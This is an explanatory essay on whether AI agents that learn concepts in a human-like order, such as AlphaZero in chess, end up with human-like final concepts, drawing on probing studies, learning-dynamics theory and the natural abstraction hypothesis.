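# Does a human-like order of learning predict human-like final concepts in trained agents?

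## What is being compared, and what would count as prediction

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, in each case starting from random moves and given only the rules. DeepMind used one design for all three games but trained a separate network for each. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

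In chess, AlphaZero's progress at first resembled a person's. Beginners learn early that the pieces differ in value, with a pawn usually counted as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined the network at many points during training and found that it too learned the value of the pieces early, before subtler ideas such as the safety of the king. After training, it was stronger than any person. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that the program won 155 games and lost six out of 1,000 against Stockfish, a program already well above human level. Later work extracted chess ideas from the network that appear to be new even to world champions.

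An agent (a program that chooses actions) may learn in a human-like order. Whether this helps predict that it will end up with human-like concepts depends on what "human-like" means at the start of training and at the end.

### How AlphaZero learns

In self-play, an agent learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that have a high policy probability, have led to high-value positions so far, and have not yet been tried often. The number of visits to each move gives a second set of move probabilities, usually better than the network's own, and the program uses these to pick its move.

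Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training reduces:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of a game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the probability from the search. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing large. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games. The formula includes no human games or human ideas.

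A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at a given point in training. McGrath and colleagues had one for every 1,000 steps of a million-step run. A seed is the random starting point of a run. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only differences between ratings carry meaning. In the conversion table of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023), a 75-point lead means an expected score of 0.60 per game and a 200-point lead means 0.76, with a draw counting as half a point. Because Elo ratings depend only on results, two agents with the same rating may have quite different ideas about the game.

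### Reading concepts off a network

AlphaZero's chess network represents a position as a pattern of activity, with 16,384 numbers at each of 20 successive layers. A probe is a small model trained to estimate a concept's value from those numbers, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues fitted such weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For a graded concept such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move), the score is r², which is 1 if the probe recovers the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average every time. Repeating the fitting and testing at every checkpoint gives a learning order, the sequence in which concepts become detectable in an agent's play or representation.

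*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes the limits of this kind of measurement. No value of r² marks the point at which a concept is definitely present, so the time at which it is said to appear depends partly on the threshold a researcher picks. A probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept, and a high score on new positions does not rule this out.

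Researchers also differ over what a concept is. McGrath and colleagues count any function that assigns a number to a position, including one that indicates whether a side still has both bishops. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept more strictly, as a unit of knowledge that contains no irrelevant information, helps to solve a task and can be passed from one learner to another. The stricter definition suits a question about what an agent knows, because a network may contain a lot of information that it doesn't use.

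### What a human-like order can mean

One comparison is with the order in which a single person learns. AlphaZero's order looks human here, because it learns simple piece values early, as beginners do. The comparison is imperfect because beginners usually get these values from a book or a teacher, so the human order partly reflects how people teach chess. AlphaZero had to work the values out from wins and losses.

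Human chess theory as a whole developed in a different order. The first book to discuss chess strategy in detail, by François-André Danican Philidor, came out in 1749, nearly three centuries after the earliest games on record. Players long considered the Berlin defence, one of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening, slightly inferior, until Vladimir Kramnik, later world champion, took it up at the highest level. A person who learns chess today meets it as one respectable reply among others, without first having to think it inferior. AlphaZero looks much less human when compared with this history. McGrath and colleagues found that its openings did not develop as human openings had. They add that the old records come from relatively expert players and pool the knowledge of many people, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its own beginner's games and follows a single evolving strategy. These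 differences between the records may explain some of the mismatch.

The order of learning may also follow from difficulty alone. Kramnik, who studied games between AlphaZero's checkpoints, said that tactical skill (short forcing sequences that win pieces or give checkmate) seemed to come before positional skill (slow plans that help many moves later). McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation based on search depth. Early in training, the policy output spreads probability almost evenly across moves, so the search uses up its fixed budget on poor moves and cannot look far ahead. As the network learns to discard poor moves, the search goes deeper, and only then can the program judge long plans properly. If this explanation is right, almost any learner with limited foresight, including a human beginner, should learn tactical skill before positional skill because of how chess works. We should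 then expect the same order in agents of all kinds, whatever they end up knowing.

### What human-like final concepts can mean

The simplest test is whether the finished agent plays the moves that strong people play, but this works poorly where several moves are equally good. In the Ruy Lopez, McGrath and colleagues found that one fully trained run of AlphaZero put 92.8% of its probability on the Berlin defence, while another put 5.5% there and 89.2% on the older reply, pawn to a6. Many players now consider the two about equal. Judged by these moves, two runs that differ only in their seed fail to match each other. Yet when the researchers repeated their probes on a second run, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. Agreement on moves can also be uninformative, because if only one move avoids checkmate, every competent player will find it.

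A second test is whether probes can recover human concepts from the network at the end of training. AlphaZero does well on this test, but a concept that probes can recover may not matter to its play. For example, Stockfish's evaluation includes an "imbalance" score, a correction for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could recover this score from the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in the value output.

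Two agents can have the same concepts but weigh them differently. Two chess players, for example, may agree that White is a knight ahead and that Black has an attack, and still disagree about who stands better. To measure how an agent weighs its concepts, McGrath and colleagues approximated its value output with the formula tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of scores on human concepts, w is a list of their weights and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. When the concepts were piece counts, the weights settled close to the pieces' conventional values.

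That result is compatible with the impression, which Silver and colleagues report and Schut and colleagues repeat, that AlphaZero gives less weight to material (the total value of the pieces on the board) than people do, though the two seem to conflict. McGrath and colleagues divided each piece's weight by the pawn's, which shows how many pawns a rook is worth to AlphaZero but not how much an extra rook counts against a safer king. AlphaZero could value the pieces relative to one another as people do while giving less weight to their total.

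### Shared, machine-only and human-only concepts

Schut and colleagues write H for the set of concepts people have and M for the set a machine has. Shared concepts are in M ∩ H, machine-only concepts in M − H, and human-only concepts in H − M. Their example from the machine-only region is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

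Human-only concepts are harder to establish, because a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Probes had little success with some concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. But McGrath and colleagues designed their probes to rely on only a small part of the network's activity, and they suspect that this design handles pawns badly because there are so many on the board.

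More basically, probes can test only for concepts that people have already defined. They can show which human concepts a network shares and which it seems to lack, but they can't find concepts that only the network has. A network could pass every probe and still hold concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Great strength also doesn't show that an agent has machine-only concepts, because the strength may come from computing power, one of the possible sources that Schut and colleagues list. According to DeepMind's comparison, AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions for each decision, while a grandmaster searches hundreds. The other sources they name are knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people have, and they count both as superhuman knowledge. A reader who considers a new combination of old ideas still human will find fewer machine-only concepts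 in the same network. The boundary between human and machine-only concepts also shifts over time, since a machine-only concept becomes a shared one once somebody learns it.

### What prediction requires

Learning order predicts final concepts only if agents with a human-like order end with human-like concepts more often than agents without one. In symbols, P(human-like end | human-like order) > P(human-like end | other order). Testing this requires knowing both rates. The counts in this table are invented.

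| Invented counts, 40 agents | Human-like final concepts | Other final concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like order | 15 | 5 |
| Other order | 15 | 5 |

The top row alone can't show whether a human-like order predicts human-like concepts. In that row, 15 of 20 agents, or 75%, ended with human-like concepts. The bottom row has the same rate, so in this invented example the order predicts nothing. If the bottom row were 5 and 15 instead, its rate would be 25%, and learning order would be a useful guide. If it were 19 and 1, the rate would be 95%, and a human-like order would be, if anything, a bad sign.

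Real studies have far fewer agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher trains four agents, all four learn in a human-like order, and three end with human-like concepts. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate then runs from about 19% to 99%, and the bottom row is blank. Training more seeds of the same program would narrow the interval, but if they all learn in the same order, the bottom row stays blank. The published runs of AlphaZero are evidence of this sort. If difficulty forces every learner into the same early order, the row can never be filled, and that order cannot help distinguish agents that end with human-like concepts from those that don't.

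A single agent can still refute a rule that allows no exceptions. If AlphaZero learned in a human-like order and has even one concept that humans lack, then a human-like order does not guarantee that all of an agent's final concepts are human ones. How often a human-like order and human-like final concepts occur together remains an open question.

Researchers need to define "human-like order" and "human-like concepts" before they count cases, because someone who chose the definitions after seeing the results could defend almost any classification. AlphaZero's order of learning is human-like when compared with an individual beginner's, but probably not when compared with the history of opening theory. Its final concepts are human-like if the standard is whether they are readable, but perhaps not if the standard is how much weight it gives to material.

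Even a full table can mislead if something else affects both the learning order and the final concepts. Suppose 20 agents train on human games and 16 of them learn in a human-like order, while another 20 train by self-play and only four do. Suppose also that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second end with human-like concepts, regardless of the order they learned in. When the groups are pooled, 13 of the 20 agents with a human-like order end with human-like concepts (65%), compared with 7 of the 20 others (35%). Learning order predicts final concepts in the pooled figures, but it adds no information once we know what each agent trained on. Pushing a self-play agent into a more human-like order would also leave its chance of ending with human-like concepts at 25%. Testing whether the order itself makes a difference requires changing it while holding the rest of the training fixed.

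## Theory of learning dynamics: why the same order can lead to different ends

Some neural networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the whole course of their learning. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a network with two layers of weights, as a model of how children learn about kinds of things. In this model, two learners can pick up the same concepts in the same order and at the same times, yet end with different ones. In larger networks, small events early in training sometimes determine which of several solutions a network reaches, so early training carries information about the final solution, though the order of learning may not.

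### One regularity at a time

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It multiplies the input by one table of weights and the result by a second, with no other operation in between, so the network is linear. After each example, training adjusts both tables slightly in the direction that most reduces the squared error.

What the network can learn depends on the correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits these correlations into patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of items to a group of properties and has a strength, s, which is larger when the mode explains more of the data. For example, if the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a strong mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate bird from fish and tree from flower.

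Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights start small and random, that learning is gradual, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another. The network then learns each mode along its own curve, whatever happens to the other modes:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

Here a(t) is the strength of the mode in the network at time t, s is its strength in the data, and a0 is its strength in the network at the start. Time t counts passes through the data. The constant τ sets the pace, and equals 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve starts at a0 and climbs towards s. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

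t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a0 − 1)

Differentiating the curve gives a growth rate of (2/τ)·a·(s − a), which explains its S shape. Growth is slow while a is tiny, speeds up as a rises, and slows to a stop as a approaches s. Stronger modes begin their rapid growth much sooner. This doesn't happen in a network with only one layer of weights, where every mode approaches its final strength at the same proportional rate and is half learned at about 0.69τ. The order therefore depends on both the network's depth and the data.

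This order resembles the one in which children learn, since they generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones. Saxe and colleagues showed that when items are related as if on a family tree, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first. When the network can tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while before falling. Similarly, young children sometimes believe that worms have bones. The network's order comes from the structure of the data and the way errors change the weights, not from anything human built into it.

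### The same order with different ends

Suppose the data contain three regularities with strengths 4, 2 and 0.5, and each starts at a0 = 0.001 in the network. The formulas give these times and amounts.

| Regularity | Strength s | Half learned at | Share learned by 3τ | Share learned by 12τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1.0τ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Second | 2 | 1.9τ | 99% | over 99.9% |
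| Third | 0.5 | 6.2τ | 4% | 99.7% |

One learner stops at 3τ and another continues to 12τ. They learn the regularities they share in the same order, but the second ends with one that the first lacks. Limited capacity can also produce this difference. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, which applies the same mathematics to networks that learn from earlier networks, notes that a network with too few hidden units learns only the strongest modes. A network with two hidden units would never learn the third regularity, however long it trained.

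Suppose two learners train to 12τ on data sets that differ only in the third regularity. It has a strength of 0.5 in both, but the items and properties it links are different. In one data set it corresponds to an idea that people have, and in the other to something nobody has noticed. Because each mode follows its own curve, the first two curves are identical for the two learners. Even if the learners shared ten regularities, a match on those ten would not show whether they shared an eleventh. At 3τ the third regularity is already present at a strength of about 0.02, compared with 4 and 2 for the first two, but a researcher would need to know what to look for.

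Different orders of learning can also lead to the same result. The one-layer network learns everything at once, but after long enough training on the same data, it makes the same predictions as the deep network. In this model, the data, the size of the network and the length of training determine the final result, so once we know these, knowing the order of learning doesn't help us predict it.

An observer who doesn't know what two learners trained on could reasonably infer from a matching order that they share an environment, and so expect their later ideas to match too. But we already know that people and AlphaZero play the same game of chess, so we learn little more about their environment from a shared early order. Someone who expects them to converge because the same natural abstractions are available to every learner needs an argument that covers the weaker regularities as well as the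 strong ones.

### Simplicity as a common cause

Practical networks are nonlinear, but they also tend to learn simple functions first, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier could account for most of what a complicated network had learned early in training, and that the network learned more complex functions later.

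Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues explain the tendency as a form of data compression in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). To send someone a data set in as few bits as possible, you can first describe a rule and then describe whatever the rule gets wrong. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the whole message only if it saves more bits than that on the errors. Suppose a complex rule takes 100 more bits to describe than a simple one and saves a tenth of a bit per example. The simple rule gives the shorter message below 1,000 examples, and the complex rule does above that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor.

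If human beginners also prefer short rules that explain a lot, simplicity is a common cause of the orders in which people and agents learn. Piece values in chess are a likely example. A few numbers help a lot in predicting who will win, so a person and a self-taught program should both find them useful early, even if the two are alike in no other way.

Simplicity bias can also keep a network from learning more complex features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks' performance fell to about chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, but stayed perfect when they scrambled the complex ones. The networks had ignored every complex feature because the simple one left no errors to correct. In chess, by contrast, counting pieces leaves many errors.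 What an agent learns next depends on which errors remain and how it can correct them, and learning piece values first doesn't determine either.

The bias comes from both the architecture and the training method. *SimBa* (2024), which describes a network design for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), traces part of it to architectural features such as normalisation layers and connections that skip layers. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes stages in the training of attention, the mechanism in language models that relates words to one another. When the weights start small, training stays near a simple solution for a long time, then abruptly leaves it in a new direction. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a simplified attention layer learns one component at a time under ordinary gradient descent, but not under an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser.

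Changing the optimiser might therefore make the agents learn in a different order, which is needed to test whether order predicts final concepts, but it could also change those concepts directly.

### When early training fixes the outcome

In the linear model, early events have little effect on the final predictions, because with complete data there is only one best set of predictions. Larger networks can often fit their training data in several ways, so a chance event early in training may determine which solution a network reaches, a phenomenon called path dependence.

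McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On the ordinary test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Another test used pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and some copies relied heavily on whether the two sentences contained the same words.

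Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of this difference in the networks' weights. They took two trained copies, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and mixed them in every proportion α between 0 and 1. The height of the barrier between the copies is the largest value of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

where L is the error, or loss, on ordinary data. A barrier of zero means that mixing the two copies never makes them worse than the corresponding average of their losses. Copies that used similar strategies generally had low barriers between them, and copies that used different strategies had high ones. The copies fell into two groups, or basins. Those in the larger basin were sensitive to grammatical structure, and those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

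Juneja and colleagues also followed networks as they trained on another task, deciding whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Some networks near the boundary between basins crossed it, but those near the middle of a basin moved further in as training continued and did not leave it. The researchers suggest that a network's early position may therefore predict its final strategy.

This is better evidence than anything in the linear model that early training can predict the outcome. But the predictor is a network's position relative to other trained networks, and Juneja and colleagues did not compare the order in which the copies acquired concepts. The finding also does not hold everywhere, since, as they point out, image classifiers usually end in a single basin once researchers match up corresponding neurons.

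Other experiments find differences between training runs that performance on familiar examples does not reveal. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small language models that learned to form questions from examples compatible with two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. With some mixtures of training data, accuracy on examples that distinguished the rules clustered near 0% and near 100% across 80 seeds. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that training loss and accuracy on familiar examples were consistent across seeds even when the learned rule varied. Some runs kept switching between rules.

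Training seems to be most sensitive at the start. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbed as little as 0.01% of a network's weights at the start of training and found large barriers between the finished networks. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances had this effect. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares the development of a small language model across four seeds. The curves had similar shapes and differed most after they began to fan out. These results suggest that runs may already be heading toward different final networks while their learning curves still look alike.

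The content of early training can also affect the final result. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They first blurred the images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then trained every network for 160 more epochs (passes through the data) on clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear images. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it came late. Early training on upside-down images did no lasting harm.

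Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical learning periods in a model related to Saxe's, where they could follow what happened inside the network. The network had two parallel pathways. When they stopped one pathway from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every mode. Doing this from epoch 400 affected only the modes not yet learned, and doing it from epoch 750 had almost no effect. The network's predictions were the same in all three cases, and only the way the modes were divided between the pathways differed.

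Kleinman and colleagues found that early training could change a network's final predictions when enough data was missing. The network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a table and had to fill in the rest. They trained it first on a table built from ten independent patterns, then on one built from five. If the switch came late, the network kept too many patterns and filled in the second table badly. With 3,000 or 4,000 entries visible, the first task no longer mattered, because fewer solutions fit the data. Starting with a table of only two patterns also did no harm. In this model, then, moving from complex to simple tasks can constrain what the network finally learns, while moving from simple to complex does not. A human-like order mostly runs from simple to complex, which makes it hard to use that order to predict final concepts.

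A human-like start could still matter if early concepts became fixed and an agent had to build later ones on them. The experiments on critical periods suggest this is possible, but they don't show that a human-like start makes the final concepts more human-like.

### From fixed data to self-play

Saxe's network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers, but in self-play the examples change as the agent improves. A pattern that hardly matters in games between beginners may decide games between strong players, so the strength s of a regularity is no longer constant.

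If, in the earlier example, better play raises the strength of the third regularity from 0.5 to 2 at time 3τ, then by the same equation the network reaches half the new strength at about 4.2τ. If the agent instead stops reaching positions where the regularity appears, the regularity's strength falls to zero and the network never learns it. The two agents have identical histories up to 3τ, and their own play determines what they learn afterwards. Something like this may explain why the two runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, since an agent that rarely plays a move gets little evidence about it. The exact learning times and the guarantee that every run ends in the same place therefore don't apply to self-play, though strong, simple regularities can probably still be expected to come first.

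Experiments in reinforcement learning are a step closer to self-play, because there too an agent's actions influence what it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese lay anywhere with equal probability, and in the rest it lay in the top-left corner. The agent often went through three phases:

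1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent stayed in each phase for a long time and then moved on quickly. Elliott and colleagues explain this with a quantity that an idealised learner keeps low, approximately nG + λ log n. Here n is the number of episodes so far, and G is the regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. The coefficient λ measures the complexity of the agent's policy, and is low when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple policy with high regret can have the lower value at first, and a complex policy with low regret can have the lower value later. Consistent with this explanation, estimated complexity rose from phase to phase, averaging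 about 28, 126 and 329 over 25 seeds.

The final policy depended on when training stopped and where the cheese was during training. In one run, the agent would still have been heading for the corner if training had stopped after 2,000 updates. Agents that only ever saw cheese in the corner learned to go there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The order of learning also varied. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 seeds in each of 12 settings. In two settings every agent skipped the second phase, and in a third only some did, but the agents that skipped it went directly to the same final behaviour.

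Unlike Saxe's model, the theory allows for data that change with the agent's policy. But it describes an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely ordinary training follows it. Their main theorem also assumes, roughly, that an agent cannot get more than the best possible expected reward by luck. Most importantly, the mouse has no opponent that improves along with it.

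## Natural-abstraction arguments and what they predict

In Saxe's linear model, whether two learners end up with the same concept depends on their data, size and training time. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives the world itself a larger role. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who has worked on the hypothesis since about 2020, argues that some concepts suit the world so well that very different learners will arrive at them. If he is right, we could predict many of an agent's final concepts without watching it learn.

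### What the hypothesis claims

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all we need to predict its effect on the rest of a machine. Noise and chaos erase almost all other information about the atoms before it can influence anything far away. Wentworth expects most physical systems to have similarly compact summaries. He also expects many kinds of learner to find approximately the same summaries, and everyday human concepts, such as trees and cars, to be among them. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, machines might all learn the same summaries while people use cruder ones.

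Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to signs of convergence in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before they hear it. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have had some success in merging separately trained networks. Of this evidence, the word learning is the least relevant to chess programs, because babies have nearly the same brains as the adults who teach them.

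Chess fits the hypothesis less well than gears do. The rules add no noise, and moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a draw. But players make mistakes, which may have a similar effect to noise. Between beginners, an extra queen often affects the result, but a slightly better square for a knight rarely does, because several blunders will follow. Between strong players, small advantages last longer. If this is right, the compact summaries of chess depend on who is playing, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people has reason to track details that people can ignore.

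### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell make the hypothesis more precise by defining a natural latent. Call two observed parts of the world X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to recover Λ, at least approximately, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

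Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains when we know X₁, and ε is a small allowance for error.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, where X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the rest. Before we know the bias, seeing many heads in X₁ leads us to expect many in X₂. Once we know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing X₁ no longer improves our predictions of X₂, so the bias meets the mediation condition.

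The bias also approximately meets the redundancy condition. If the two halves have 1,000 flips each and contain 612 and 597 heads, they give estimates of 0.612 and 0.597. An estimate from 1,000 flips is typically off by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000), or 0.015. With halves of ten flips, the typical error would be 0.15 and the two estimates could easily be 0.5 and 0.8, so the bias is a natural latent only of a long run.

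Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. The complete list of the first 1,000 results makes the halves independent, because it leaves nothing to learn about the first half, but we can't recover it from the second half. We can usually tell from either half whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this doesn't make the halves independent, because a coin may favour heads by a little or a lot.

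Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both halves, and each has a latent that makes the halves independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Bob's latent must contain anything the halves have in common, or the halves would not be independent given it. Alice's latent is something they have in common, because either half alone is enough to recover it. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if either half alone is enough to recover her latent, because Bob could use the full list of results from either half as his.

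The result still holds, with a small error, when the conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, treating every bias as equally likely in advance. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has mostly heads, compared with 1 bit without knowing either. By their theorem, any latent that makes the batches independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that question.

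In chess, the two parts could be the halves of a large collection of games, and the latent could be a list of figures such as how much an extra rook improves a player's chances. Either half should give nearly the same figures. But the guarantee applies only where two learners make the same predictions. If a grandmaster and AlphaZero both predict that White will score 0.95 with an extra rook, their natural latents for such positions should translate. If the grandmaster predicts 0.50 in some quiet position and AlphaZero predicts 0.65, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latent behind AlphaZero's prediction will translate. We would expect to find machine-only concepts in such positions.

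The theorem doesn't depend on how or when a learner acquired its latent, so it gives us no reason to treat learning order as a clue to final concepts. It also doesn't show that natural latents exist in every case, or that learners will use them. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect that learners often will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, so a system with limited room to pass information along should tend to use it. Human short-term memory fits that description fairly well. AlphaZero's network has far more room to describe a position, so it is presumably under less pressure to compress.

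### What strong and weak convergence predict

In the strongest version of the hypothesis, every sufficiently capable learner ends with the same concepts. If people are among these learners, then

P(human-like end | human-like order) = P(human-like end | other order) = 1

and learning order adds no information. An agent that understood king safety before it could count pieces would still end with the same concepts as everyone else.

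The claim that all learners converge on the same final concepts is hard to reconcile with the apparently machine-only concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. A defender could reply that people haven't finished learning chess. But then no human has reached those final concepts, so the probability that an agent ends up with human-like concepts is 0 rather than 1, whether or not it learned in a human-like order. In either case, learning order doesn't help predict whether an agent's final concepts will be human-like.

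Early agreement is weak evidence for strong convergence, because simple and useful ideas like piece values should come early under almost any theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give strong convergence a probability of 50%, and that an early match on piece values has a probability of 95% if strong convergence is true and 90% if it is false. Seeing the match raises your probability of strong convergence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the match involved a subtle concept instead, with the same 95% probability if strong convergence is true but only 30% if it is false, yours would rise to 76%. Matches on late, difficult concepts are therefore much better evidence than matches on early, easy ones.

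Wentworth's own version is weaker. He accepts that the concepts a learner acquires depend partly on what it sees and what it cares about. A person who has always lived near the equator may have no concept of snow, but would learn it quickly after seeing some. In his view, learners draw their concepts from a common set of distinct ones. One learner may have the concept of a tree and another may lack it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree concepts, all equally natural. He also allows that a machine with enough hardware might use concepts too large for a human brain.

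Agreement then depends on shared data, goals and capacity, and AlphaZero differs from people in all of these. It learned from its own games, which may contain many positions people rarely reach. People want concepts they can remember at the board and explain to a pupil, but AlphaZero's training rewards neither. AlphaZero can also examine far more positions per move than people can. People might therefore recognise a machine-only chess concept if they saw enough examples, or it may be too large for them to grasp. Neither possibility refutes the weaker hypothesis. A human-like learning order could be a sign that an agent's data, goals and capacity resemble ours, but we can usually check those directly.

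The common stock might also contain several good ways to handle the same problem. On a "unique" reading of the hypothesis, each problem has one natural set of concepts, while on a "useful" reading it has a limited number of good sets, and learners may settle on different ones. Sea navigation seems to fit the useful reading. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagined a reference island and followed its position against the stars as they sailed. Western anthropologists, used to bird's-eye charts, struggled to understand this method, and the navigators had just as much trouble with the charts. Both groups had human brains and faced the same task, but they used different tools.

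Learning order is most likely to matter on the useful reading. If training can lead to several equally good outcomes, early habits could determine which one an agent reaches, as may have happened when two runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez. We would still need evidence that human-like early learning tends to lead to human-like final concepts.

### AlphaZero as evidence, and what would count against the hypothesis

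Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, treats McGrath's findings as support for natural abstractions, because AlphaZero learned many human concepts without seeing human games. Mini doesn't find this very surprising, since chess is something of a toy example, but thinks the experiments still provide some evidence.

The results support the claim that human concepts are among those that other learners find, because the network could have played well while representing the game in a way that simple probes could not read. But the probes tested only for known concepts, so the results are not evidence that the network has no others.

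The hypothesis is hard to refute with single cases because it is a claim about "most" learners, so a defender can treat each case as an exception. A better test would be to give strong chess players many examples of a machine-only concept that is small enough for a person to hold in mind. If they still could not learn it, that would be evidence against a common set of concepts that all general learners can use. Schut and colleagues came close to this test when they tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

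Another test would be to train several agents on the same data with the same goal and capacity, then check whether their concepts translate into one another. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained count somewhat against strong convergence, since some relied much more than others on words shared between two sentences. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same algebra task with the data in the same order, learned different representations in different orders. A defender of strong convergence could answer that such networks are small or have not fully mastered their task. That answer would be less convincing if two superhuman chess agents of equal strength had concepts that could not be translated into one another.

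### Objections to the theory

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's work, objecting that its mathematics deals with information but ignores the form that information takes. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Scrambling a message with one of them preserves all its information but makes it useless to a reader. Similarly, AlphaZero's network could contain all the information needed to work out a human concept even if no probe could find that concept. Wentworth agreed in his reply that this was a gap. His 2025 theorem with Lorell leaves it open, because it guarantees only that one latent is a function of another, and that function may be arbitrarily complicated.

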